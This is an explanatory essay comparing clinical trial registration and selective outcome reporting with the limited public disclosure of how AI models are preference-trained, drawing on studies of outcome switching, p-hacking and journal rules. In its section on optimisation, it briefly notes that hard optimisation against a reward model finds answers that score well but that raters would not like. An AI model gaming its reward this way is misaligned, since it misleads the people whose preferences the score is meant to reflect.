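# What clinical trial registries suggest about disclosing how AI models are fine-tuned

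## Selective reporting in trials and preference training in AI

A clinical trial registry is a public database where researchers file a medical trial's plan, and sometimes its results, with dates. Registries exist largely because researchers and drug companies have often published the results they liked and left out the rest, a practice known as selective reporting. Efforts to curb it over the past two decades have included registration, journal rules, laws and public tracking.

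Developers of AI models now face a related demand. Fine-tuning, the further training a developer gives an already trained model to change its behavior, does much to shape a chatbot's manner, its readiness to refuse requests and its tendency to flatter. People outside the company usually learn little about this training. Trial registries are an obvious precedent for a remedy, but how good a precedent depends on what registration did in medicine and how closely a training run resembles a trial.

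### Trials, outcomes and registry entries

In a randomised trial, investigators assign participants by chance to either the treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo. Chance tends to spread the differences between people, known and unknown, evenly across the groups, so if the groups' results later differ by more than luck would explain, the treatment is probably the cause. Randomisation does not control what investigators do with the results, as Prieto, Ucci and colleagues stress in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026), so investigators can run a trial impeccably and still publish a distorted account of it.

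An outcome is anything investigators measure because the treatment might affect it, such as deaths, days in hospital or questionnaire scores. Most trials have several. The primary outcome is the one investigators name in advance as the main test of whether the treatment works, and they normally use it to calculate how many participants they need. The other outcomes are secondary.

The World Health Organization (WHO) sets a minimum of 24 items for a registry entry, including the sponsor, the treatments, the planned number of participants, the date of registration, the date of first enrolment and, eventually, a summary of results. For the primary outcome, the entry must give a name, a method of measurement and a time point. WHO gives the example of depression, measured by the Beck Depression Score 18 weeks after the end of treatment.

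The dates in a registry entry matter as much as the outcome. ISRCTN, one of the registries, lists a trial as prospectively registered only if it was registered on or before the day the first participant enrolled. Jones, Keil and colleagues note in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (2015) that registries meeting WHO's standards must also keep a history of changes. Readers can therefore find the outcome that was listed when enrolment began.

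Registration can expose selective reporting only if the entry is specific. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* gives the example of "change in depression severity". An investigator who registers that outcome without naming a scale can pick one later, and nobody can show that the investigator switched scales.

### Unpublished trials, omitted outcomes, switched outcomes

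Suppose the investigators of WHO's imaginary depression trial dislike their results. They might publish nothing, so people who read only journals wouldn't know about the trial. They might publish an article that looks complete but leaves out some of the outcomes they measured. Or they might engage in outcome switching, which here would mean presenting something other than the Beck score at 18 weeks as the main result without saying that the plan was different. Omission and switching often occur together, because an article that drops its registered primary outcome needs another main result.

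Researchers who compare registry entries with articles usually sort the discrepancies into five types. The counts below come from the review by Jones and colleagues, which combined results from studies covering 1,288 trials. Some of those studies left categories blank, so the true totals are probably higher.

| Type | What differs between registry and article | Trials (of 1,288) |
|---|---|---|
| New outcome | The article's primary outcome does not appear in the registry | 173 (13%) |
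| Omission | The registered primary outcome is missing from the article | 116 (9%) |
| Timing | The outcome is the same but the time of measurement is different | 105 (8%) |
| Demotion | The registered primary outcome appears as a secondary one | 94 (7%) |
| Promotion | A registered secondary outcome appears as the primary one | 63 (5%) |

The mix of discrepancies varies by field. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals. The timing of the primary outcome had changed in 32 of these trials, and only 4 had a new primary outcome.

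Investigators sometimes have sound scientific reasons to change an outcome, so a discrepancy does not prove bias. Prieto and colleagues would judge a change by when it happened, what reason the investigators gave and whether they had already seen the results. Still, the changes do not look random. In a 2009 comparison that the review cites, Mathieu and colleagues found discrepancies in 46 of 147 trials. They could determine the direction of the change in only 23 of those trials, and in 19 of the 23 it favoured a statistically significant result.

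### Why choosing among outcomes misleads

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if a useless treatment would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. One test of a useless treatment therefore yields a false positive about one time in twenty. Now let the investigators measure ten outcomes, each independent of the others, and test every one at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all ten find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. That leaves

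1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

a 40% chance of at least one false positive, the figure given in *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research*.

*Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance for drug companies from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a lower figure, a risk of about 22% for ten independent outcomes. Both figures are right. A 5% test usually counts false positives in either direction, and half of them would make a useless drug look harmful. Only the half that make it look beneficial would help a company seeking FDA approval, so the FDA calculates the risk as 1 − 0.975¹⁰. Real outcomes are also seldom independent (a patient who sleeps better will probably report less anxiety), which tends to lower both figures.

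Measuring ten outcomes is not wrong in itself. Parker and Weir point out in *Multiple secondary outcome analyses* (2022) that each test keeps its own 5% error rate however many others the investigators run. If all ten results are reported and nine found no significant effect, readers can take those nine into account when judging the tenth. But if only the tenth is reported, and it is presented as the outcome the investigators had always planned to test, readers will assume the chance of a false positive was 5%, when the chance of at least one across the ten tests was 40%. A registry entry filed before the trial lets them find out about the other nine.

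Selective reporting can also be hidden in how a single outcome is defined. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 case study that reanalysed one randomised trial using eight definitions of "bleeding". The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups and equals 1 when they are the same, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect, ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. Depending on the definition, data from the same patients could provide strong evidence of benefit or none. The reanalysis showed how much the original investigators could have changed the result by choosing a definition, but not that they had chosen theirs for that reason.

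### Preference training, step by step

Preference training fine-tunes a model towards outputs that people, or another model standing in for them, rate as better. It starts from a language model that has learned to continue text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar facts, like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from that base model, answers in two sentences and stops. Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then move on to preference training.

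**Guidelines.** The developer decides how the model should behave, including how to handle a medical question, when to refuse and how long an answer should be. It then turns these guidelines into instructions for raters, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Some developers publish their guidelines, and OpenAI released the rater instructions for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. For most current models, outsiders can at best read the general guidelines, not the instructions given to raters.

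**Prompts** come next. These are the questions and requests on which raters will compare answers, and their mix determines which topics the training covers. The developer knows what share concerns computer code, for example, or comes from real users' conversations, but an outsider generally does not.

For each prompt, the model writes two or more answers and a rater picks the better one. Raters often record how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which answer won and which lost. The rater may be someone working for a data vendor, a customer choosing between two replies, or another AI model. The preferred answer can still be wrong, because it only has to be better than the alternative. In mathematics, software can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Raters are also influenced by preferences that aren't in their instructions,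 such as a liking for long answers or for answers that agree with their own opinions.

Vendors deliver human judgements in batches, typically over about six weeks for a smaller contract, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. The developer knows who made the judgements, what instructions they followed, and which batches it discarded. Outsiders know very little of this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and the balance of human and AI judgements used in the latest models is unknown.

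**Reward model.** The developer then trains a second model to predict the judgements. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns two such numbers into a probability:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 points 88%, and a lead of 3 points 95%. Adding ten to every score would change none of these chances, so a score of 7 has no meaning alone. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty is about 0.13 when the answer the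 rater chose was 2 points ahead, and 2.13 when it was 2 points behind. An outsider who obtained a list of scores would still need the reward model, or the comparisons used to train it, to learn which qualities raise a score. Developers of leading models seldom release either.

**Optimisation.** The language model now writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise its average score. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what raters want and hard optimisation finds answers that score well but that raters would not like. The developer knows how large the penalty was, how long training ran and which other signals were mixed into the score.

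Direct preference optimisation, a method introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, making each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. An auditor of a model trained this way has no reward model to inspect, so the preference data is even more important.

**Choice among variants.** InstructGPT followed a short early recipe, with roughly 10,000 example answers, 100,000 comparisons and another 100,000 prompts for optimisation. Tülu 3 used about a million examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. According to Lambert, leading commercial models go through many rounds of training, and developers sometimes train several specialised models and merge them. Full details remain unpublished. This process gives a developer several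 trained versions, or variants, to choose from for release. The public sees the chosen variant but not how many others the developer trained or how they scored.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 items, several of which match the steps above: instructions to the people who produce data, sources of machine-generated data, training stages and their objectives, and the models that a model is derived from. The average score was about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the most opaque topics. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but 55 of the items were new and the team had made others stricter, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. None of the 100 items covers variants that a developer trained and set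 aside.

### How far a training run resembles a trial

In the proposed comparison, a trial's plan corresponds to a training plan, which is a dated statement of the guidelines, data and methods the developer intends to use. The primary outcome corresponds to an evaluation that the developer names in advance as the main test of whether the training worked. An unpublished trial corresponds to a variant that the developer trained and tested but never mentioned. Outcome switching corresponds to setting out to improve results on one evaluation and then announcing success on another.

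The arithmetic of the ten outcomes also applies to AI models, with a qualification. Picking the best of ten model variants is ordinary engineering and may well produce a better product, whereas picking the best of ten trial outcomes doesn't improve the drug. The problem arises when the developer reports the same score it used to pick the variant, because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. This happened on the LMArena leaderboard.

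The comparison is weaker on timing. In a trial, "in advance" means before the first participant enrols, but AI development has no equivalent date because developers revise their models continually. Each round of preference training also depends on the last, since the most useful judgements are of answers from a recent version of the same model. A plan filed before the first round would be out of date by the third. Trial investigators can change their plans through dated amendments that give a reason, but an amendment's credibility depends on whether they had already seen the results, and AI developers look at results all the time. The comparison is probably strongest for a single public release, using an evaluation that the developer has kept out of earlier rounds.

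Outsiders also lack different information in the two fields. Trial registries deal mainly with hidden results. A drug trial's entry can identify the treatment by its generic name, dose and schedule, but a fine-tuned model has no equivalent short description. Describing what the developer did to it requires the guidelines, the comparisons and the reward model, which are bulky and commercially valuable. A filing for AI would therefore have to cover much more of the treatment itself, in this case the fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues listed candidate items in 2023.

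### Filing, accuracy and bias

A claim that a disclosure rule "worked" can mean three things, one of which is that people filed. Much of the evidence is about filing because anyone can check it by looking at dates.

Checking whether a filing was accurate requires someone to compare documents. Prieto and colleagues cite a comparison of 110 trials with results on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. In 20% of them, the primary outcome values on the registry did not match those in the journal article.

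The third question is whether reporting became less biased. This is the hardest to establish because it requires some idea of what investigators would have published without the rule. Prieto and colleagues describe a review of 600 trials, only 123 of which had a registry record or protocol that the reviewers could find. The reviewers judged 110 of those 123 to be free of any risk of bias in reporting the primary outcome. Publishing a plan may make investigators report more honestly, or careful investigators may simply be the ones who file plans, in which case forcing the others to file might change little. Similarly, an AI developer could publish an accurate training summary on time and still announce only its best scores.

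## Registration as a condition of publication in medical journals

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include the editors of leading medical journals such as *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had entered it in a public registry by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule covered trials that started on or after 1 July 2005, as Oostrom (2024) explains in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*. Investigators with older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register them.

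The editors made their announcement the year the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) came off the market. *Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) reports that evidence that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks had existed since 2000, but the main article on the trial left out findings on cardiovascular safety.

Decker and Ottaviani (2023) note in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* that entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, name the primary outcomes but need not include a full statistical analysis plan, and few do. Investigators can revise an entry at any time, and the registry shows the latest version first, so readers have to look for the original outcomes. A 2007 US law separately requires investigators to register many trials, but it allows them until 21 days after the first enrolment, so they can meet the legal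 deadline and still break the journals' rule.

### How often journals published unregistered trials

Each journal could enforce the rule only by rejecting papers, including some it might otherwise have wanted to publish. Trinquart and colleagues pooled 40 studies that had checked whether published randomised trials were registered, covering 8,773 trials in total. About 53% were registered. In the 24 studies that also checked dates, only about 20% of trials were registered before enrolment, and roughly two-thirds of the registered trials were registered late.

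Trinquart and colleagues estimate that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015, and that the share registered prospectively rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013. These are averages, and the share registered prospectively ranged from 4% to 90% across studies. Some of the trials began before the rule existed, but about a third of those that started enrolling after 2005 were still unregistered.

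Decker and Ottaviani give a much higher figure, reporting that investigators registered about 80% of recent drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov on time. But they drew their sample from the registry, so it excludes unregistered trials.

A study quoted by The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, found that most journals that publish trials neither required prospective registration nor encouraged it in their online instructions. Editors and publishers told the researchers that they feared losing good papers to other journals and shutting out studies from developing countries. Some doubted that small or exploratory trials needed registering. Investigators turned away by one journal could usually publish in another, which weakened the penalty for not registering even at journals that imposed it.

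### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, and each had direct costs above $500,000 a year. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication, and all of the later ones were.

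Kaplan and Irvin suggest that investigators could previously measure many things and present the most successful as the main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. If those investigators had been free to make it the primary outcome, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin also tested other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so a shift toward comparing new drugs with effective older ones, which would make a benefit harder to show, is an unlikely cause. Failure to publish is also unlikely, because the institute's large trials are nearly always published and hiding disappointing ones would have raised the success rate. The researchers could not rule out the institute's growing role in designing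 trials, the CONSORT reporting standards that journals were adopting over the same period, or better background care, which leaves a new treatment less room to help.

The trials' dates raise a more serious problem. Kaplan and Irvin checked that trials were registered before publication, not before enrolment. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, so most of them must have been enrolling patients before the registry existed. Thirteen of the 25 were published before 2005, the year the ICMJE rule took effect, and only one of those 13 found a benefit, so the rule did not start the fall in positive results.

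The trials' primary outcomes also changed. At least 9 of the 17 successful early trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can often shift without preventing heart attacks or deaths. Only 4 of the 25 later trials used such a measure, and one of those 4 was among the two later trials that succeeded. The change might be a sign of selective reporting, if early investigators chose those measures because they had come out well. It might equally reflect a decision by the institute to fund trials with more demanding outcomes.

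Trial size could also explain the drop from 57% to 8%. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* describes 120 very large trials, of which only 33 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Some of the later heart trials, such as those of the Women's Health Initiative, were also very large. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow a causal conclusion, and the evidence that registration caused the drop is weaker than it looks from the two percentages alone.

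### Comparing trials registered on time with the rest

Researchers can compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period so that changes over time don't distort the comparison. The Publication Plan's *Trial registration may be associated with reduced publication bias* (2015) says that 70% of unregistered cardiovascular trials reported positive results, compared with 52% of registered ones. But *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (2017), which was not limited to one specialty, found little evidence of a difference, whether investigators registered their trials before or after enrolment began.

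Either result is hard to interpret if careful investigators are more likely to register, as Decker and Ottaviani's data suggest. Among the trials they studied, 58% of those registered on time had an independent committee monitoring the data, compared with 46% of the others. Trials registered on time were also more likely to conceal from patients and investigators who was receiving which treatment.

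Decker and Ottaviani therefore looked for a more specific sign of selective reporting. They took 10,120 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,810 drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Investigators had registered 3,604 of these trials by their start date and 1,206 afterwards, so Decker and Ottaviani were comparing timely with late registration. They converted each p-value to a z-score, which grows as the p-value shrinks and equals 1.96 at a p-value of 0.05.

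If nobody selects results, z-scores just above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, should be about as common as those just below, since nothing about a drug's effect changes at that point. A jump there suggests that investigators withheld results that narrowly missed significance, or tried different analyses and reported the ones that gave the best results (p-hacking). Decker and Ottaviani found that, among trials registered late, results were about 54% denser just above the threshold than just below it. They found no significant jump among trials registered on time. They also found none for secondary outcomes in either group, which fits the idea that investigators had less reason to manipulate results that mattered less.

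The jump also came mainly from trials whose investigators had registered very late, after more than a tenth of the trial's duration had passed. This could be because registration prevents manipulation, since late registrants have had more time to see results, or because the least careful teams register latest.

To separate these explanations, Decker and Ottaviani compared results close to the threshold. Within 0.2 on either side, which corresponds to p-values from roughly 0.03 to 0.08, 63% of results from late-registered trials were significant. The share was 8.6 percentage points lower for trials registered on time. The gap grew to about 10 points when they added sponsor fixed effects, which in effect compare only trials with the same sponsor, and to 12 with all their other controls.

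Sponsor fixed effects remove any trait that a sponsor brings to all its trials, so the gap can't come from some sponsors being more careful than others in all their trials. But a large company or university sponsors trials by many teams. A careful team may register on time and report honestly while a careless team with the same sponsor does neither, and the adjustment doesn't remove that difference. The registry has too little information about individual researchers to allow a comparison within teams.

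The result also depends on the width of the window. The table gives the gap in percentage points, and a negative number means that a smaller share of results was significant in trials registered on time.

| Window around 1.96 | No adjustment | Same sponsor | Same sponsor, all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 0.05 | −8.7 | −6.0 | −16.2 |
| ± 0.10 | −6.8 | −0.2 | +4.5 |
| ± 0.15 | −9.0 | −10.3 | −13.6 |
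| ± 0.20 | −8.6 | −9.9 | −12.1 |
| ± 0.25 | −6.8 | −5.9 | −5.4 |
| ± 0.30 | −4.6 | −3.5 | −1.9 |
| ± 0.40 | −4.2 | −2.3 | +0.5 |

In the two same-sponsor columns, only the estimates at 0.15 and 0.20 are statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. Some instability across windows is unavoidable, because narrow windows contain few results and wide ones pick up real differences between the drugs. Still, Decker and Ottaviani chose 0.2 as their main window partly by inspecting the data, a choice that a plan filed in advance would have settled. The jump among late-registered trials is good evidence that selective reporting was more common in those trials, but the evidence that registration itself made the difference is much weaker.

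Decker and Ottaviani's sample also leaves out most trials. Only 43.5% of the eligible trials on ClinicalTrials.gov had posted any results, and 9.5% had posted the kind of exact p-value the analysis needed. They think the trials in their sample were among the better-run ones and expect worse manipulation in the rest.

### Who paid for psychiatric drug trials

Oostrom examined whether psychiatric drugs do better in trials funded by their own manufacturers. This was possible because different companies and universities have often tested the same two drugs against each other. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, for example, beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 comparisons that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three with other funding.

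Oostrom found that antidepressants and antipsychotics appeared 49% more effective in trials that involved the drug's manufacturer or marketer. This sponsorship effect was 0.17 standard deviations, on top of an average advantage of 0.35. Observable differences in dose, trial length or patients explained little of it. Much of it seems to have come from companies not publishing unfavourable trials.

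The effect was 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in those published later. It was 0.19 in trials that were not preregistered and close to zero in those that were, although this second difference is significant only at the 10% level. These results are better evidence for registration than the heart trials because they compare the same drugs, so the difference can't be due to later drugs being worse.

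The timing still makes it hard to attribute the fall in the sponsorship effect to the journals' rule. The effect fell gradually, and it kept falling after the 2007 US law and other moves towards openness. Registered trials appeared about ten years later than unregistered trials of the same pair of drugs, so the comparison depends heavily on the statistical adjustment for publication year. Antidepressant trials typically took four years from registration to publication, so many of those published soon after 2005 had begun before the rule.

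It is also unclear how registration would have caused the improvement. Oostrom found results for only 23% of the 163 relevant antidepressant trials that investigators registered between 2006 and 2010. If companies were still not reporting most trials, registration had not taken away their main way of making a drug look better, though it did let outsiders see which trials were unreported.

Separate evidence confirms that reporting in this field improved. The University of Oxford's *New review shows improved transparency in antidepressant drug trials* describes a comparison of journal articles on four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013 with the FDA's records. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA classed as negative, or 47%, compared with 11% for older antidepressants. The other eight were either unpublished or presented as positive. The university attributes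 the improvement to numerous policy changes, including registration.

### A direct test of the journals' rule

Albert Fang, Grant Gordon and Macartan Humphreys tested whether the rule reduced selective reporting. They planned to compare p-values from before and after 2005 in journals that had adopted it, using the share just below 0.05 and the share below 0.001. If the rule had worked, results that barely reached significance should have become less common. They registered their analysis before looking at the data and invited other researchers to predict the result (*A New Year puzzle from Macartan Humphreys*, 2014). They found no evidence that the rule affected publication bias. They had not published the study in a journal when later researchers cited it.

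Readers of the plan pointed out weaknesses that bear on this null result. The three researchers had only the year of publication to go on, so they could not separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that happened around 2005. They also had no comparison group of journals without the rule. One reader added that editors might continue to prefer significant results, accepting registered trials that succeeded and leaving the others to lesser journals. The average across the whole literature could then stay the same while the leading journals looked no better or even looked worse.

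Another possible explanation is that registration rates were low. Because investigators often ignored the rule, it may have had little effect on the average p-value even if registration worked well for those who complied. The findings of Fang and his co-authors are therefore compatible with those of Decker and Ottaviani, since Fang's team studied a loosely enforced requirement and Decker and Ottaviani studied trials that investigators had registered on time.

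### Registered outcomes that still changed

Registration can prevent outcome switching only if investigators report the outcomes they registered or someone notices when they don't. Across the 27 studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, the primary outcome in the article differed from the registered one in a median of 31% of trials (interquartile range 17% to 45%).

The figure was higher, at 41%, in studies that used outcomes registered prospectively. This is probably the better guide, because comparing an article with an entry from before enrolment reveals changes that a late entry would hide. Someone who registers after seeing the results can enter the outcome that the article will feature, and the two will match. The higher figure doesn't mean that registering early encourages switching.

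In the median study that examined the direction of the changes, half of the changes favoured a statistically significant result. The true share may be higher, because the effect of many changes was impossible to judge. Leading journals did not clearly do better. Two of three comparisons found no difference between general medical and specialist journals, and the third found more discrepancies in surgical journals.

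These findings show that editors who required registration often published articles that contradicted the registry entry. We can't tell from them whether outcome switching became less common after 2005, because nobody could make the same comparison for trials without an entry. Editors can reject an unregistered paper after quickly checking for a registration number, but to find a switched outcome, someone has to read two documents side by side, as the COMPare and PRE-REPORT projects later did.

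### Registration with and without a full analysis plan

Economists also register randomised experiments, and their experience helps show how much a brief registry entry can achieve. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles in 15 leading economics journals. Results from registered experiments were less likely than others to be statistically significant at the 5% level, but the difference was under 2 percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

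Some registered experiments also had a pre-analysis plan, a document setting out the hypotheses, outcomes and statistical methods in detail. Among results near the significance threshold, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in experiments with a plan than in those that were only registered. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that journals were 2.09 times as likely to publish a significant result as a non-significant one when the experiment had no plan, and 1.38 times as likely when it had one.

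Researchers who write detailed plans may also be more careful in other ways, so this comparison has the same weakness as those in medicine. Brodeur and colleagues also counted an experiment as registered if the entry came before the experiment ended, a much looser deadline than the ICMJE's. Only 29 articles met a stricter test based on the start date. Registration in economics may therefore appear to have failed partly because researchers registered late.

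A short entry may also constrain a drug trial more than an economics experiment. The economics articles contained about 51 relevant tests each, while the drug trials in Decker and Ottaviani's sample had about two exact p-values each for primary outcomes. An entry that names one primary outcome therefore leaves a drug investigator few choices, while an economist can still make many that the entry does not mention.

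Evidence from medicine also supports detailed plans. In 2013 the SPIRIT guidelines gave investigators a 33-item checklist for trial protocols, covering outcomes and statistical methods, and leading journals endorsed it. In *The Unfolding SPIRIT of Science*, Guzman, Jelveh and Kogut examined 10,072 p-values for primary outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov. They found signs of p-hacking in academic trials but little in industry trials. Academic trials that began after SPIRIT showed less of it, and so did trials whose registry entries followed the guidelines' wording more closely.

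This before-and-after comparison is open to the same doubts as the one for the heart trials, but Guzman and colleagues also had a comparison group. In a separate set of more than 300,000 medical articles, p-hacking fell after 2013 only in those based on clinical trials, the only kind of study that SPIRIT covers. That makes a general change in medical publishing a less likely explanation. However, signs of p-hacking remained in academic trials that began after the guidelines appeared.

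## Checking published trials against their registered outcomes

In October 2015 a team at the University of Oxford began checking every new trial in five leading medical journals against the outcomes its investigators had specified in advance. When an article departed from the trial's plan without disclosing the change, the team wrote the journal a letter for publication. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes the results for the 67 trials the journals published over six weeks.

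### Letters to five journals

All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing the CONSORT reporting standards. Under CONSORT, authors should report every outcome they specified in advance, and declare and explain any change made after the trial began. The team therefore counted a declared change as correct reporting and did not judge the reason for it.

For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial started. If none was public, the researcher used the last version of the registry entry from before the start date. The researcher then searched the article and its appendices for each outcome listed in the protocol or registry entry. A second researcher checked the work and a senior clinician repeated it. Assessing a trial took between one and seven hours, and *The Lancet* accepted letters for only two weeks after an article appeared.

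The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%) and sent a letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published | Primary outcomes correctly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 of 9 |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 4 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | 18 of 22 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | 24 of 34 |
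| *The New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 22 | 20 | 0 | 27 of 28 |

The 87% figure makes the reporting of primary outcomes look worse than it was, because trials also needed letters for discrepancies in secondary outcomes. NEJM articles correctly reported all but one of their primary outcomes, yet 20 of the 22 NEJM trials needed letters. They left out more than half of the planned secondary outcomes and added 63 new outcomes without labeling them as new. Across the five journals, articles correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones.

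The letters had little visible effect. *The BMJ* formally corrected one trial, and *Annals* corrected a statement about data sharing in another. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter, so many readers had probably read the trial long before the letter appeared. The team had hoped to continue after the six weeks but gave up because of the workload and the rejections. The project had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the letters made authors or editors more careful later.

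### A hepatitis C trial, from registry entry to article

One of the NEJM trials tested sofosbuvir-velpatasvir, a 12-week drug treatment for hepatitis C. The investigators had registered two primary outcomes, and the article reported one of them correctly. The table shows how the other primary outcome and four further outcomes appeared in the plan and in the article.

| Planned outcome | What the article reported | COMPare's assessment |
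|---|---|---|
| Patients stopping treatment because of adverse events (primary) | 1 of 624, among the safety results | Reported, but as a secondary outcome |
| Virus undetectable 4 weeks after treatment ended | Results for the fourth week of treatment | Missing |
| Virus undetectable during treatment, up to 8 weeks | Results for weeks 2 and 4 | Missing at the planned time, with two new time points |
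| Change in the amount of virus since the start | The average at the start, with no later average | Missing |
| Treatment failure, judged by the virus | None during treatment and one afterwards | Correct |

NEJM did not reply to the team about these outcomes, but it gave journalists a document listing six supposed errors in the assessment. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. The editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it. They also suggested that readers could work out the change in the amount of virus from other figures in the article, which was impossible without a later average. On treatment failure, they defended the article against a criticism the team had not made.

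None of this suggests that the drug worked less well than the article claimed. The article reported that only one patient stopped treatment because of an adverse event, so moving this outcome to the secondary outcomes hid very little. The example is stronger evidence that checking is hard, since editors at a leading journal misread a time point while examining this trial.

### What editors and investigators objected to

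NEJM and JAMA said they lacked space to report every outcome. But the articles in the five journals added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each, so space can't be the whole explanation. NEJM also said interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but each reader would then have to repeat up to seven hours of work. JAMA considered errors in registry entries a matter for the registries' operators.

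The editors of *Annals* objected that registry entries were often vague or out of date, and said they relied on protocols instead. The team also preferred protocols, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol dated before the trial began. One trial's article said its protocol was available on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. In April 2016 *Annals* started requiring authors to submit protocols for publication with their trials. It told journalists it had planned the change before the team raised its concerns.

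*Annals* also argued that investigators sometimes discover that they planned the wrong outcome, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". CONSORT already allows outcomes to be changed as long as authors declare the change, but they declared only 14% of the new outcomes in their articles.

The editors had a stronger argument when they said that the discrepancies they had reviewed did not alter the trials' conclusions. The team replied that CONSORT makes no exception for harmless discrepancies and that a permissive culture also lets misleading reports through. That is a good reason to declare every change. However, the team did not measure how often the discrepancies made a treatment look better, so COMPare's figures show how well journals complied with CONSORT but not the amount of bias.

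The totals also depend on how one counts. The team treated each time point as a separate outcome, which gave 21 undeclared new outcomes for one *BMJ* trial that had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years. The trial's investigators objected to this method. CONSORT supports it, and investigators can mislead readers by picking the most favourable time point. Still, 21 new outcomes sounds like a much bigger departure from the plan than two questionnaires given several times.

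The assessments seem to have been accurate. The team posted its workings online, where authors and editors had strong reason to look for mistakes, and it knows of only two errors among 756 discrepancies.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report in a companion article that 20 research teams replied to the 23 published letters. Nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements about outcome reporting. The PATHWAY-2 investigators, who tested drugs for resistant high blood pressure, had a more substantial defence. They said they had listed every outcome in the registry before they learned which patients had received which treatment. If so, they could not have chosen outcomes to suit the results. But CONSORT still required them to tell readers about the changes they had made after the trial started.

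### Changes hidden in a registry entry's history

The outcomes listed for PATHWAY-2 on ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2015 differed from those listed in July, and neither set matched the protocol of June 2015. Someone checking the article could reach different conclusions depending on which of these three versions they compared it with.

Suppose the investigators in WHO's imaginary depression trial register the Beck score at 18 weeks and find no benefit. They notice a benefit at 6 weeks, change the registered time point to 6 weeks and publish that result. The article now matches the latest version of the registry entry, and only someone who opens the earlier versions will find the switch.

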